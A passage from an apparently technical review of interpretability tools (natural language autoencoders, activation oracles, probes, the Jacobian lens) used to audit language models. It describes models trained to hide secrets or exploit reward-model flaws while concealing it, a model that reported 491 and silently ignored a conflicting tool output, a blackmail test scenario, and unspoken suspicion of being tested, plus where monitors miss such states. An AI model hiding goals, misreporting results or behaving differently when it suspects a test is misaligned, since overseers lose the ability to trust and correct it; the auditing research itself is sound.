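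An auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidates, so sampling is more practical. Bauer and colleagues took ten samples per question on the same kind of task and kept an answer only if at least eight agreed. Accuracy rose from 46.6% overall to 94.3% among the kept answers, but the rule kept only 19.4% of cases. It discarded nearly all the wrong answers and about three fifths of the right ones, leaving a right answer in about 18% of all cases.

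This trade-off is good when false alarms do serious harm and missed findings do not. But agreement measures only how consistently the oracle answers, and an oracle with a strong default could give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement is also harder to judge for explanations of a model's behaviour than for single words, because two explanations may agree in part or use different words for the same idea.

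The scores may also mean something different on other tasks. Torrielli and colleagues needed only five labelled secret words to tune the sampling, but they tested it on other secret words. All four oracles were also trained with the same recipe. We don't yet know whether 80% agreement about a model's beliefs would mean 80% accuracy.

### Claims about the text and claims about the model

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that their results on false claims apply only to claims about the input text. A researcher can check a claim that the text cites the *Sillok* by reading the text, but has no comparable way to check a claim that the model suspects a test or intends to mislead its user.

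Šekrst and Geld compare this with experiments on choice blindness. In a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and on some trials the researchers secretly swapped the faces. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. A later analysis found few systematic differences between these explanations and those for real choices. The researchers could identify the false explanations because they had a separate record of each choice, but there is usually no such record of what a model was thinking.

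False claims about the text are a good reason to be suspicious of claims about the model. The same reader generates both kinds in the same way, often in the same paragraph, so if it makes up quotations, it may well make up descriptions of the model's thoughts too. But the error rate for claims about the text could be a poor estimate of the rate for claims about the model, for several reasons.

Claims about a model's current plan could be false less often than claims about details of the text, because the activation may not need to encode those details. For example, a model may need its plan to predict the next token, but not the exact name of a source it processed 200 tokens earlier. A reader could then be right about the plan and wrong about the name. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly suggest that describing internal processing may help reconstruction more than quoting the text does.

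Claims about the model's thoughts could be false more often than claims about the text because of the warm start, in which the reader learned from descriptions written by Claude. Claude could check its descriptions of the text against the text, but it had to guess what the model was thinking. The reader therefore learned from many accurate descriptions of texts but no verified descriptions of thoughts.

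Scoring methods also differ, and an error rate based on the text can count a correct claim about the model as a mistake. When Opus 4.6 mistook an English-speaking user for a native Russian speaker, the reader's claim about the user's language was a useful clue to the model's behaviour. But a judge who saw only the English message would have found no support for it.

The share of claims that are false also depends on how common the claimed content is. Suppose a reader mentions deception for 90% of activations that encode it and 1% of those that don't. If 10% of the activations encode deception, about 91% of the mentions are correct. If only one in 1,000 does, about 8% are correct, even though the reader's error rates are the same. The hidden aims that auditors look for may be very rare, unlike themes such as "historical writing", which are common in ordinary text.

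Researchers can measure the error rate directly only by planting the answer. In the secret-word models, for example, the right word is known and doesn't appear in the text. The oracles named it in 22% to 43% of cases when they had to answer in free text. But a secret word is simple content with a name, and the inspected models were trained specifically to give hints about it. An aim that a model acquired by accident during training may be harder to put into words, and Šekrst and Geld point out that an ordinary model has no planted answer to check against.

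## Does a correct reading show that the model uses the information?

A reading can be true and can come from the activation, yet describe something that has no effect on what the model does next. Suppose a model processes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", and a reader describes the activation at "is" with the word "spider". Someone who reports this result might be making any of four claims:

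| Claim about the information | In this example | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| A reader can recover it | A reader can get from the activation to "spider" | "Spider" appears far more often than with control activations |
| It is explicit in the activation | The activation represents a spider, and not just clues that point to one | A simple readout, such as a linear probe, finds it in new texts and does badly on suitable controls |
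| The model uses it | The representation of a spider helps to produce the answer "8" | Changing that representation and little else changes the answer as predicted, for example to "6" for an ant |
| The model believes or intends it | The model takes the animal to be a spider | The same representation has fitting effects on many kinds of behaviour, and simpler explanations fail |

The claims get stronger from top to bottom, but a later claim doesn't always imply the earlier ones, because a model might use information that no simple readout can find. A correct reading with good controls supports only the claim that a reader can recover the information.

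### The reader may have worked it out itself

The activation at "is" might encode only that the text involves an animal, webs and legs, and the reader could infer "spider" from those clues. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this the most worrying weakness of a reader that is itself a language model, because it could describe structure that the activation doesn't contain. Linear probes and sparse autoencoders presumably have less room to do this because they apply simple linear operations. But they may also miss information that the activation stores nonlinearly, so a linear probe's failure to find "spider" doesn't prove that the reader inferred it from clues.

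Researchers had a similar dispute about probes several years earlier. Hewitt and Liang pointed out in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a representation that preserves everything about a sentence. High accuracy may then show only that the probe has learned the task.

To measure this, they built control tasks. In part-of-speech tagging, a probe has to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on, with 45 possible tags. In the control version, every word gets a random tag, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The model has no reason to represent these tags, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the percentages for the first layer of ELMo, an early language model:

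| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the small network could have reached that accuracy largely by memorising words. Selectivity can also change which layer seems to represent a property better. A linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first (96.6% against 97.2%), but more selective (31.4 against 26.0).

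A language model is far more expressive than either probe, so the worry applies even more to readers. Random tags are a poor way to measure it, though. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) used a prompted language model as the probe, and it got 74.48% of random tags right, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Selectivity would have ranked it as the worst probe tested, contradicting the paper's other results. The researchers therefore questioned the assumption that success on random tags must come from the probe alone. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects to how Hewitt and Liang built theirs. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but its random tag never changes, so the best strategy on the control task is simply to memorise each word's tag.

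Random tags show how much a probe could have learned from its labelled examples. But a language model used as an untrained reader needs no such examples to get from "spins webs" to "spider". It learned that during its original training, so a random-tag test wouldn't detect it.

The need for a control that the suspected shortcut could solve does carry over from this debate. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predicted whether patching in a state from a model's chain of thought would succeed. Patching works more often with states from early in the chain, so a probe could do well just by detecting the position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes at the main layers did better than their controls.

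In the spider example, the reader could take a shortcut by inferring the animal from the clues. A suitable control would be a text that mentions webs, legs and animals but gives the inspected model no reason to identify a particular animal. If the reader still writes "spider", its answer to the original prompt is not evidence that the inspected model had already identified the animal.

### Explicit information that does nothing

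A probe may recover information that a model encodes but never uses. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) discusses this problem and cites amnesic probing as one response. This method, from Elazar and colleagues, removes a property from the model's representations and tests whether the model's behaviour changes.

A newer method makes it possible to read a concept and intervene on it with the same vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens. The researchers measure how a small change to an activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the last layer's activations at that position and later ones. They average the result over positions and 1,000 prompts:

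$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by the unembedding matrix ranks the vocabulary by how strongly the activation pushes the model, on average, toward writing each token now or later. Each token has its own direction at layer $\ell$. The researchers can swap the amounts of two tokens' directions in an activation, such as those for "spider" and "ant", without changing the rest of it.

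On the prompt about webs, the lens showed "spider" in Claude Sonnet 4.5's middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from "8" to "6". Across 50 prompts with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 and 54% in Haiku 4.5, which supports the claim that the models use the information.

In another experiment, the same kind of reading was correct, but changing the information it identified did not affect some tasks. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence inserted into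 the text.

Across eight passages, the lens showed the language about equally often in all four tasks. The model needs some information about the language to continue in Spanish, but that information evidently reaches the output by another route. So a claim that a model uses the information a reading describes has to specify the task.

### A patch can open a route the model wasn't using

Changing an activation and getting the expected output is strong evidence, but it can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied a finer form of patching that replaces only the part of an activation along one direction $v$. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the amounts of $v$ in the activations from prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

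$$h_B + (p_A - p_B)\,v.$$

The problem arises when $v$ lies halfway between two directions. The activation's component along the first direction differs between the prompts but doesn't affect any later part of the model. Changing the component along the second could change the output, but this component is the same for both prompts, so it normally contributes nothing to the difference between their outputs.

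For example, suppose the activation is (2, 0) for prompt A and (0, 0) for prompt B, and only the second number can affect the output. Patching A's component along the diagonal into B's activation turns (0, 0) into (1, 1). The output changes because the second number is now 1, a value it had for neither prompt. The patch created this effect, so the change in output doesn't show that the model encoded the difference between the prompts along the diagonal and used it.

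Makelov and colleagues found such a case in a task where the model must choose which of two names completes a sentence. A direction in one layer seemed to carry the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that this part of the model contributes almost nothing to the task. They also connected the effect to experiments in which researchers could edit a fact at a place in the model that didn't store it.

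In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024), Wu, Geiger and colleagues object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, and they attribute the practical examples to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Both sides accept the arithmetic but disagree about what should count as an illusion and how often illusions occur in practice.

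This mechanism may matter less for readings, because experiments with edited readings change the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues consider such illusions less likely. Still, an intervention can show that a direction can change the output without showing that the model relied on it beforehand. A failed intervention is also ambiguous, because an experiment that disables one part of a model can miss information the model does use. Makelov and colleagues cite work by McGrath and colleagues in which later parts of a model made up for a disabled one.

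### Steering with an edited reading

A natural language autoencoder can turn text back into an activation, which allows a researcher to test a reading by editing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. They edit a reading $z$ to get a new version $z'$.
2. The reconstructor $R$ rebuilds an activation from each version, and they take the difference, $\Delta = R(z') - R(z)$.
3. They scale the difference and add it to the model's activation $h$ at the token that the reading describes:

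$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The strength $\alpha$ sets the length of the added vector relative to that of the activation. At $\alpha = 0.5$, the added vector is half as long as the activation.

In their first test, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 complete a rhyming couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the readings at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in those readings, then steered the model at the line break only.

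At strengths of 0.5 and above, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The researchers put the success rate at about 50%. Some of the other lines were odd, such as one ending with "a mouse in a house of a cat", so the edit didn't give the model a fully coherent new plan.

They also tried replacing the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited reading, scaled to the original length. This had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, with an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning. They suggest that in Opus the plan may matter more at another layer, be spread over several tokens, or be lost in an imperfect reconstruction.

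Denamganaï measured how large the last problem can be in a different NLA. A one-token edit rotated the rebuilt activation by 1.6 degrees, but the rebuilt activation was already 22 degrees away from the true one. Replacing the activation would introduce an error about 14 times as large as the rotation caused by the edit. Subtracting one rebuilt activation from another removes much of this error, because both contain it.

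The scaling then enlarges the difference that is left. Two vectors of length 1 that are 1.6 degrees apart differ by a vector of length 0.028, so steering at a strength of 0.5 would enlarge such an edit about 18 times. The rabbit edit changed many words, so it probably needed less enlargement. Even so, the steered model isn't simply in the state that the edited reading describes. The test shows that the direction has an effect at the chosen strength, which may be much larger than the direction's natural size.

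### Changing "reward" to "penalty"

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", the steering vector may just have made the model more likely to write that word. The second test avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Without the formula, Opus 4.6 always gave an odd number. With it, the model almost always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward.

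The readings at the final ">" of the formula included the claim that even numbers are rewarded. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty", averaged the resulting difference over five readings and added that average at the same token. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector of the same kind, and every answer was still a number. The result is evidence that the edited direction carries information the model acts on, and it is better evidence than the rhyme example because the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number.

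But Opus 4.6's choice between odd and even depends on small details of the prompt and on the numerical details of the computation, and the researchers report that the experiment doesn't seem to replicate on the public API. A random vector is also a weak control, because it has no particular connection to rewards, whereas almost any vector related to penalties might discourage even numbers.

A harder control would make the same change in a sentence that a person wrote without reading the activations, and steer with that difference. If this worked equally well, the steering result would show that the reconstructor can turn "penalty" into a useful vector, but would add little evidence about the original reading.

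### What a successful edit leaves untested

The difference $R(z') - R(z)$ depends mainly on what changed between the two texts. If each sentence added a separate vector to the rebuilt activation, the unchanged sentences would cancel exactly. The reconstructor isn't exactly additive, but the unedited text should still contribute little to the difference.

The reading in the rhyme experiment also contained an invented line about wearing a white jacket and painting in the summer. That line was the same in both versions, so the model's switch to "mouse" is no evidence for it. To get causal evidence for another claim in the same reading, a researcher has to edit that claim separately.

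*VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shows that a direction built from flawed readings can be useful. Vitenko trained an NLA on Qwen3-1.7B and read its activations at 35 points in one solution where the model was about to write doubts about its own work. In each reading, he replaced the last paragraph, which predicts the coming text, with a fixed paragraph that predicts the next step of the solution. He averaged the 35 differences into one direction and added it at paragraph breaks while the model solved other problems. On the GSM8K mathematics test, the model wrote 45.8% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell by only 0.82 percentage points.

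The direction worked even though the NLA was poor at rebuilding activations from reasoning, with an FVE of 0.30 compared with 0.63 on web and chat text. One reading also quoted a sentence that wasn't in the solution, although it correctly described the model finding a contradiction.

Vitenko states that his results don't show the readings were necessary, because he didn't test hand-written texts in their place. Directions from other solutions were also nearly identical to his (cosine similarities of 0.93 to 0.999), which suggests that the fixed paragraph mattered much more than the details of any reading. The effect of an edit also doesn't always match its wording. When he replaced the last paragraph with one that predicts doubt, the resulting direction didn't make the model doubt itself more.

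### When is "believes" or "intends" justified?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the reward experiment as evidence that the reading captures the model's belief about its situation. Šekrst and Geld offer a weaker interpretation, in which steering puts the edited content into the model and the model may simply react as if its prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. Steering would change the answer in the same direction whether the edited state was a belief, a representation of the instructions or a disposition towards certain outputs. They raise the same objection to claims that a model believes it is being tested.

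The experiment measured only which number the model chose, and separating these possibilities would require measuring other behaviour too. A mere disposition to write odd numbers should have no effect when the model answers in words. If the model believes that even numbers are penalised, the same edit should also change its answers about which numbers earn a reward and its predictions about someone else's score, and a later message that corrects the formula should cancel the effect.

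The Jacobian lens experiments include a test of this broader kind. The same exchange of "France" for "China" can change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such exchanges worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength. A representation is more like a belief if many later computations can use it than if it affects only one output, though nearly half of the trials failed even at double strength.

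Claims about intentions also need evidence about timing, because a plan should influence the steps that lead to its goal. When Sonnet 4.5 completed a couplet that began "The soldier marched into the night", the lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, which then ended with "coming fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the ending to "morning light". The word before the rhyme also changed, so the model had used the planned ending to choose it. This is good evidence of planning over a few words, but it doesn't show that the model has a lasting aim that it would pursue in other conversations.

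### Why silence proves little

A reading may omit information that the activation encodes even when that information matters to the model. An NLA's readings are short, and training rewards what helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what most affects the model's behaviour. With an FVE of 0.7, the reconstruction misses 30% of the variance. The concepts that the Jacobian lens can identify account for at most 10% of an activation's variance, so in principle an NLA could omit all of them and still reach an FVE of 0.7.

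Readings can even miss what a model has just written. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 wrote that it suspected it was being tested, but the readings at neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion. Šekrst and Geld warn that regulators might treat the absence of such a reading as exoneration.

How much silence should count depends on how often the reader mentions the concept when it is there. Let $p$ be the initial probability that the activation encodes the concept, and $r$ the chance that the reader then mentions it. If the reader never mentions it by mistake, the probability after one silent reading is

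$$\frac{p(1-r)}{p(1-r) + (1-p)}.$$

With $p = 0.5$ and $r = 0.3$, a reading that doesn't mention the concept lowers the probability only to 41%. Ten such readings would lower it to about 3% if they were independent. But if the reader can't detect the concept, $r$ is zero and no number of these readings changes the probability. For an unknown aim, researchers have no activations from which to estimate $r$.

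### Information that a model can't put into words

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that activations contain "unverbalizable" information, in a form that the model can't express in language. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or other cue. The model may react to the trigger every time and still be unable to name it, even when techniques that examine its internal mechanisms can detect it. They call the concern speculative and write that it hasn't appeared to be a barrier in their audits. This is only limited reassurance, because auditors usually can't tell when they have missed something.

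*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* mainly claims that a small part of a model's activity is in a format the model can report and reason with flexibly, while much of its processing runs outside that format. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, compares this to the difference between a plan a person can describe and the brain circuits that adjust their posture.

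The researchers tested the difference by splitting vectors for individual concepts into two parts. To get each vector, they took the activation just before the model's reply to "Tell me about" some concept and subtracted the average for 100 others. The first part approximated the vector with up to 16 of the lens's directions and captured only 6% to 7% of its variance. The second part was the remainder. The researchers then asked the model to think of, say, a sport and name it, and used one of the two parts to exchange its choice for another. The replacement reached the model's top five answers in 59% of trials with the first part but only 5% with the remainder, although the researchers scaled both parts to the same length.

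A model can also use information that is missing from the verbalizable part. In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with lines of a fixed width, which requires counting the characters in each line. The lens showed almost no numbers, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't change where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked the model for the length of a line, numbers appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the answer from "46" to "65". The model used the count in both tasks, but the lens detected it only when the task required the model to state the count or reason with it.

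These results come from a lens that lists single tokens, so they don't show what a generated reading would miss. An untrained reader might well have the same gap, because it relies on the model's existing ability to put vectors into words. Training could teach a reader to interpret other parts of the activation, much as a probe can. To test this directly, one could give a trained reader the activations from the line-width task and check whether it can state the count before anyone asks the model for it.

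A backdoor that training has reinforced often enough might work like the line count. The researchers warn that a misaligned behaviour could become a fixed circuit that runs without appearing in the lens, and that the lens may not show a plan whose central concept has no single-token name. Generated text isn't limited to single tokens, but a reader can write out a trigger phrase only if it can get the phrase from the activation. Researchers could measure this by planting backdoors with known triggers and comparing how often a reader writes out the trigger with how often a probe detects it.

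## What has the technique found in audits of models?

An audit checks a model for behaviour its developers don't want or don't know about, often shortly before release. In the best-documented audits, researchers got a possible explanation from a reading and then supported it with a different method. Simpler methods sometimes worked just as well, though, and claims about what a model privately suspects remain the hardest to check. Researchers therefore also practise on models with planted secrets, where they know the right answer.

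### Secrets that models learned to keep

Cywiński and colleagues built three kinds of secret-keeping models in 2025, and Karvonen and colleagues tried activation oracles on all of them:

- **Secret word.** Twenty copies of Gemma-2-9B each learned to help a user guess a word, such as "moon" or "gold", without ever writing it.
- **User's gender.** Copies of the same model learned to answer questions as if the user were always a man, or always a woman, and to deny knowing which.
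- **Hidden instruction.** Llama-3.3-70B learned to decode an instruction in its prompt, follow it and never reveal it. The instruction is in base64, a standard encoding of text as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols.

The source prompts were outright demands for the secret ("This is a demand, not a request. What is the word?"), and the models gave harmless replies. The oracle received the activations from the whole prompt and a direct question about the secret.

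The oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that reads a model's internals, which was based on the logit lens. On hidden instructions, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier internal method scored 52%. The oracle also beat the earlier internal methods on gender, where sparse autoencoder features had done best. It needed one question per task, while Cywiński and colleagues had used hand-tuned pipelines of up to four steps.

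The strongest simple alternative to reading activations is for the auditor to start the user's message with words like "The secret is" and let the model finish it. This presumably works because the model learned to keep the secret when speaking as the assistant, and much less so when writing as the user. The oracles matched or beat the best methods of this kind on two of the three tasks and did worse on the third.

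The hidden instruction is also a weaker test than the other two because it is in the prompt in base64, which anyone who has the prompt can decode, although Karvonen and colleagues write that none of the secrets can be recovered from the prompt alone. The secret word and the gender come only from fine-tuning.

An oracle's question also reveals that there is a secret word, a hint that a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is not given. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) applied the released NLAs for four open models, without further training, to copies of those models that hid "moon", "ship" or "snow". The readings named the right word at 14% to 27% of token positions.

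A control makes this result persuasive. The three copies of each model received identical user messages, none of which contained any of the words. At positions in these messages, the readings named the copy's own word 12% to 25% of the time and another copy's word at most 2.8% of the time. Neither the text nor the reader could have produced this difference, because both were the same for all three copies.

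### Reading what fine-tuning changed

An auditor who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can read the difference between their activations on the same text. Subtracting one activation from the other removes much of what they share, including information about the text.

A reader trained on whole activations might not be able to do this, so Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, first tested the released NLAs on word analogies. For example, one could take the activation for "king", subtract the one for "man", add the one for "woman" and look for "queen" in the reading. At the word's own position, the expected word appeared in 80% to 87% of readings, and the subtracted word almost never did. The readers can evidently handle simple sums and differences like these.

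Fine-tuned models can still be too easy a test. Minder and colleagues (2025) found that narrow fine-tuning leaves clearly readable traces in activation differences, often strongest in the first few tokens. If a model was fine-tuned only on risky investment advice, finance may show up in the difference even when the text is about something else. Ordinary post-training mixes many kinds of data, so there is no reason to expect one topic to show up in everything the model processes.

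Karvonen and colleagues tried to make the test harder by making ordinary conversations half of the training data. They trained Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B separately on risky financial advice, bad medical advice and encouragement of dangerous sports, producing six models. The oracle read the activation differences at the first ten tokens of a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, and was asked the neutral question "Can you describe what is happening in this text?" An agent based on GPT-5 then guessed the topic of the fine-tuning from ten of the oracle's answers.

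A grading model scored these guesses from 1 to 5, where 2 means that the agent found the rough topic but didn't notice that the advice was bad. The oracle and Minder and colleagues' Activation Difference Lens both averaged about 2, slightly better than an agent that could only talk to the models.

Karvonen and colleagues argue that a score of 2 was close to the maximum. Only one of the six models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions at a significant rate (18%), so there was little general misbehaviour to find. But the models still gave bad advice on their own topic, and under the grading scheme an auditor gets a 4 for naming the topic and noticing that something about it is unsafe. A better auditor could arguably have scored higher.

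Blasi Núñez and colleagues used the same grading scheme on three fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B, with five runs per method. The black-box agent could send the models up to five prompts, while the agents with readings sent none.

| Fine-tuned on | Activation Difference Lens | Activation oracle | NLA | Black-box agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
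| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Mean | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

All three methods that use activations beat the black-box agent. Their ranking is less certain, because the oracle's lead over the NLA comes mainly from the finance model. On the other two models, the NLA averaged slightly more than the oracle (2.54 against 2.40).

The NLA's writing style lowered its score. Its readings usually began with a genre label, such as "blog-style article", and mentioned the real topic only in passing. The agent mistook the recurring label for the important signal. Trusting repeated claims is usually good advice, but an auditor who followed it here would make the same mistake.

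The group also read differences for the secret-word models, this time with neutral prompts. The secret word appeared most reliably at tokens before the user's message. The difference at these tokens doesn't depend on what the user writes next, so an auditor doesn't have to think of a prompt that brings out the secret. The result also fits the worry about narrow fine-tuning, since the trace is present before the conversation has a topic.

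The readings mentioned the secret word "book", and to a lesser extent "song", for nearly every copy, so finding them in readings of the right copy means little. Training the Qwen NLA further on differences raised the share of readings that named the right word from 9.2% to 35.8% on seven words it hadn't trained on, and wrong secret words stayed rare. The same training for Gemma-3-12B raised the figure only from 5.9% to 10.0%.

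### Why did Claude answer in Russian?

A real audit has no planted answer to check findings against. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate why an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. They tested in three ways whether the model identified these users as foreign speakers.

The researchers first tested whether the word "vodka" in the user's message had prompted the model to answer in Russian. They replaced it with "champagne", and the model still answered in Russian. Readings from before that word in the original message also referred to Russian.

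They then counted mentions of languages in the readings of five conversations that ended in Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the readings mentioned the language of the reply well before the reply, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. A general tendency of the reader to mention languages would not have produced this pattern.

The idea kept appearing, often without any plausible cue, so the researchers suspected the training data. If someone had translated foreign prompts into English but left the replies untranslated, the model would have learned to guess a user's "real" language from faint hints. The researchers later found training examples of this kind.

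This is probably the best case for the technique, because the bad data exist whether or not the readings are right. But the readings may not have been necessary, since an engineer who noticed Russian replies to English prompts might well have searched the training data for mismatched languages straight away. Retraining without the bad examples would be the most direct test of whether they caused the behaviour.

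In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a mathematics problem was 24 but kept writing 48. Before using NLAs to investigate, the researchers already suspected that the model had memorised problems with wrong answers. They credit the readings with helping to trace the behaviour to its origin in the training data.

### The tool that returned 492

In automated tests during the audit of Opus 4.6, the model sometimes ignored surprising tool outputs. In one example, the user gave it an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and asked it to run code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict, despite an instruction in its system prompt to report results accurately.

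According to the readings, the model worked out 491 before it called the tool and then relied on its own answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributed to an output. Features for "ends with 91" were active while the model processed the problem. The model drew on both its own result and the tool's when it wrote its answer, but more strongly on its own.

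The graph shows when the model had the answer, which the transcript does not. It was already clear that 491 came from the model, because the only other number given was 492.

The readings also mentioned deception and an incorrect result, but only at the token where the model wrote the answer. The researchers infer that the model noticed the discrepancy at that point and hadn't planned to deceive. The graph doesn't test this inference. The inference relies on earlier readings not mentioning deception or an incorrect result, but readings can omit things that the model represents.

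### Unspoken suspicion of a test

Safety tests are less informative if the model recognises them, because it may behave better than it would in real use. Auditors can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it might suspect one without writing so. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use to blackmail him. In one run, it didn't blackmail him and never mentioned a test, but one reading of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

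Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured this systematically with their 50-token rule, which flags a transcript if any of the 50 readings mentions a test. A grading model judged the readings, and it agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of 186 readings. The hard part was distinguishing a reference to a test from a mere description of the task. For instance, "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, but "methodically analyzing Django/sentry code" did not.

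The measure flagged more than 5% of transcripts on ten of 16 tests, seven of which tested alignment and nine capability. On seven of those ten, the model never voiced any suspicion. Anthropic gives some of the individual rates: 26% on SWE-bench Verified (a set of programming problems), 16% on a test of destructive actions while coding, and under 1% on conversations from claude.ai users who had agreed to share them.

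The researchers treat the 4% rate on ordinary coding sessions (two of 50) as an approximate noise floor, but 50 sessions are too few to estimate it precisely. Two hits are compatible with a true rate between about 0.5% and 14%. A test with a 6% rate is therefore not clearly above the floor, while SWE-bench Verified, at 26%, is.

A model's real suspicion cannot be observed, so the researchers changed conditions that ought to affect it and checked whether the measure changed to match. In one check, they compared tests with real use. They also made two kinds of intervention.

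In the first experiment, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations at every layer. They computed it by taking the activations for a prompt stating that the model was being tested and subtracting those for a similar prompt without that statement. Adding the vector raised the measured awareness of being tested on all six tests, and subtracting it lowered it. But the vector was also added to the layer that the NLA reads, so the NLA may have just detected the vector. A separate set of runs on three alignment tests is somewhat more informative, because subtracting more of the vector steadily reduced both the measured awareness and the suspicions that the model wrote down.

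The other intervention made the prompts more realistic without changing the model. For example, a chemistry question with four lettered options became a message from someone who had just run the experiment and wanted to know which compound they had made. Measured awareness stayed the same or fell on all 11 tests, though several of the differences were within the noise. But the rewriting also removed the visible features of an exam, so a reader that reported only the format of the text would mention tests less often even if the model's awareness had not changed.

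Šekrst and Geld accept that the three checks show that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This is useful even if the state falls short of a belief, because auditors could use the measure to compare two versions of a test and choose the one that scores as less like a test.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the percentages only for comparisons, because they have no absolute meaning. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time, and reading 100 tokens instead of 50 would raise the rate without any change in the model.

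The blackmail test shows that the measure can miss suspicion the model voices in its reply. It was the only test on which the model voiced suspicion in more than 5% of transcripts, and measured awareness was lower than voiced awareness. Sampling explains part of the gap. If a suspicion takes up 40 tokens of a 4,000-token reply, 50 random tokens have only about a 40% chance of including any of them ($1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$). But readings taken next to the written suspicion also missed it, so better sampling wouldn't have closed the gap completely.

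Torrielli and colleagues studied which tokens an auditor should read, using 4.7 million readings of transcripts that involved either concealment or prompt injection (text that tries to hijack the model's task). They counted a success when a reading was about the threat. On three of their four datasets, reading 5% of the tokens gave 95.8% of the success rate of reading all of them. Their selection rule used only the structure of the chat, such as whether a token belonged to the user's message or to the markers around it, and it usually did better than signals computed from the model's activations. But each dataset put the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, so the rule could learn which part to select. A suspicion that may arise anywhere in a long reply would be harder to locate.

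Auditors can also look for test awareness with methods that take less compute. They could ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from an evaluation, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the model might work this out only when asked, or answer dishonestly. A linear probe avoids both problems, as they acknowledge, and takes much less compute to run. In Chalnev's experiments with a similar autoencoder, which Denamganaï describes, linear probes classified the same activations better than the readings did. A probe is the obvious alternative when auditors already know what to look for.

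### A model trained to exploit its graders

The most complete test of NLAs in an audit used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 made by Marks and colleagues. Its training data included documents about an invented Oxford study that listed 52 flaws supposedly shared by all reward models, which score answers during training. One supposed flaw is a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and hide that it was doing so.

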